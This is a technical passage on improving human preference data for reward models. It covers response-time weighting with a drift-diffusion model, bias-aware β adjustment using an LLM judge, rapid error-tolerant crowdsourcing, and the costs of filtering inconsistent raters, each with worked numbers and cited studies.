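The average preference of a group can differ from its majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer reply B and 40% strongly prefer reply A. In the drift-diffusion model, where evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, suppose the first group has a drift of −1 and the second a drift of 2. The average drift is 0.2, which favours A. But with the boundary b at 1, A wins only 46% of the votes, so an ordinary reward model would score B higher.

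Response times contain the missing information, because people with strong preferences answer faster. In this example, the average time is 0.48 for those who prefer A and 0.76 for those who prefer B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on how long the answer took. When b is 1, the weight is 4 for an answer after 0.2 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 and 0.16 after 1. The paper proves that these weighted choices average out to the group's true average drift, even if each person answers only once.

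The weights depend on b, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, since high boundaries make very fast answers rare. Their basic formula is

b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−s × time)) / √(2s)

for a large value of s, which makes slow answers contribute almost nothing to the average. They also give a version that converges faster.

This method works only if everyone has the same boundary. A deadline lowers the boundary, and a tired rater may also settle for less evidence. Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries vary, their boundary estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group. Suppose every rater has a drift of 0.5, but half are hurried and have a boundary of 0.5, while the rest have a boundary of 1. In a very large sample, the method would use a boundary of 0.5 for everyone. The estimated drift would be correct for the hurried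 raters but only about 0.06 for the others, because their slower answers would get almost no weight. Hurried raters would then have roughly nine times as much influence, and any bias the deadline caused would also count more.

A simpler formula has a similar problem. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that with the boundary at 1,

strength of preference = average choice / average time

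where choices again count as +1 or −1. At a drift of 0.5, unhurried raters have an average choice of 0.46 and an average time of 0.92, which gives the correct strength of 0.5. With the boundary at 0.5, both averages fall to about 0.24, which gives a strength of 1. The formula makes a hurried preference look twice as strong as it is.

One solution is to estimate a separate boundary for each known condition, such as one for labels given under a deadline and another for labels given without one. Echenique and colleagues suggest grouping labels by observable features like task type or interface. This is another reason to record the conditions, though grouping can't correct for a mood that nobody recorded.

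Reading time also complicates the correction, since a rater may need a minute to read two replies before weighing them. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed delay, but not yet for one that varies randomly between people. For long replies, they suggest including reply length as a feature in the model.

The test on real data used 98 people's choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. Estimates that used response times matched the average of the participants' individual preferences slightly better than estimates that didn't (a similarity of 0.998 against about 0.994, where 1 is perfect). Choosing between two sums involves much less reading than choosing between two chatbot replies.

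The available evidence from human labels used to train AI is less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's comparisons by speed in a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and used the ranking to train a reward model. Response time was a poor signal of preference strength. The raters had also filled in categories and written justifications, which may have hidden any link between speed and preference strength.

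### Giving biased labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust β, the reliability parameter in the Bradley-Terry formula, separately for each label. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

where θ (theta) is the threshold for suspicion and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a label with D at 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D at 0.8 gets 0.05.

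Lowering β for suspicious labels can correct a systematic error, even though a low β normally describes random error, because those labels then count for very little. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, equal weights favour the biased answer by three to one. With the weights above, the correct label counts 0.95 and the other three together count 0.15. The correction fails if all four raters choose the biased answer, because there is no correct label to rely on.

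Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to reveal biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first number or idea they encounter. Each question had a known best answer and a typical biased answer. The researchers generated the labels themselves instead of using human raters, then trained language models on those labels. The table shows how often the trained models gave the best answer.

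| Correct labels for each biased label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 for 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 for 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, the model gave the best answer 42.4% of the time, so the adjustment made training useful even when most labels were wrong.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how accurately the judge detects the bias. For each of the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjustment improved the results by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to find the types on which the judge's scores were in the wrong direction, and reversed the scores for those types.

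A developer has no such answers for the two replies to the distressed woman. If the judge considers all reassurance a bias, the method will discount raters who had good reasons to choose the warmer reply and replace their taste with the judge's. Horter and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret only choices of a kind psychologists have long found less rational. That defence is much stronger for errors about probability than for disagreements about tone.

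### Letting workers make mistakes at high speed

Some errors are predictable enough to allow very fast labelling. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. Workers took 378 milliseconds on average to react, so three or four more images had usually appeared before they pressed the key.

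A single key press isn't enough to identify the right image, so Krishna and colleagues combined presses from workers who each saw the images in a different random order. They gave the most credit to images shown about 400 milliseconds before each press and added up the credit across workers. The images next to the dog changed from worker to worker, so only the dog regularly appeared at that interval before a press.

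With five workers per image, 97% of the images the method selected were correct, the same as with three workers at normal speed. The method took a tenth of the working time but found only 81% of the target images, compared with 96% at normal speed. With ten workers per image, it also found 96% in a test on one type of image, and still took about a fifth of the normal time. A survey found no clear increase in workload. The method also worked for judging whether tweets were positive, at a quarter of a second per tweet.

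The method worked much less well when workers had to notice that something was missing. When asked to react to images without a dog, they caught only 31%. Unusual images were also a problem, as 72% of the missed images were atypical examples of their category. Adding workers won't fully correct a shared tendency to miss unusual images, so a dataset made this way may contain too few unusual dogs.

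This method is poorly suited to comparing chatbot replies. Raters can't read two replies in a fraction of a second, and they often need to notice what a reply leaves out, such as a necessary warning.

### The cost of removing inconsistent raters

A short test identifies inconsistent raters poorly, although filtering them out looks cheaper than any of these corrections. Suppose careful raters give matching labels on 82% of repeated pairs and careless raters on 68%. If the developer keeps everyone who matches on at least eight of ten repeats, about 26% of careful raters will fail and 33% of careless ones will pass. More repeats would reduce these errors but cost more.

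Filtering can also remove people whose inconsistency is informative. Suppose 70% of raters have clear views and choose reply A 70% of the time, while the other 30% feel torn and choose each reply half the time. The whole group chooses A 64% of the time. If the developer removes the torn raters, the figure rises to 70%. The reward model then shows a stronger preference than the group has, with the gap between its scores for the two replies growing by almost half. If the torn raters mostly come from one culture or have similar experiences of loss, the dataset also loses much of their point of view.

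No study seems to have shown yet that removing inconsistent raters improves a trained model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded incomplete or suspicious judgments and then all ties and slight preferences, which left 291 of 972 judgments. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of these correctly. But the test set also contained only clear preferences, so the result doesn't show whether excluding the rest helped.

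Kaufmann and colleagues offer some evidence for an alternative that keeps every rater. They trained a reward model to give larger score differences to pairs on which four raters agreed more strongly, and the model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. This method needs several independent ratings per pair, and it would make the model worse if the raters had copied each other.

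A developer could test filtering fairly by training one model on the labels that remain after filtering and another on a random sample of the same size drawn from all the labels. New raters, chosen without regard to their consistency, would then compare the two models' replies.
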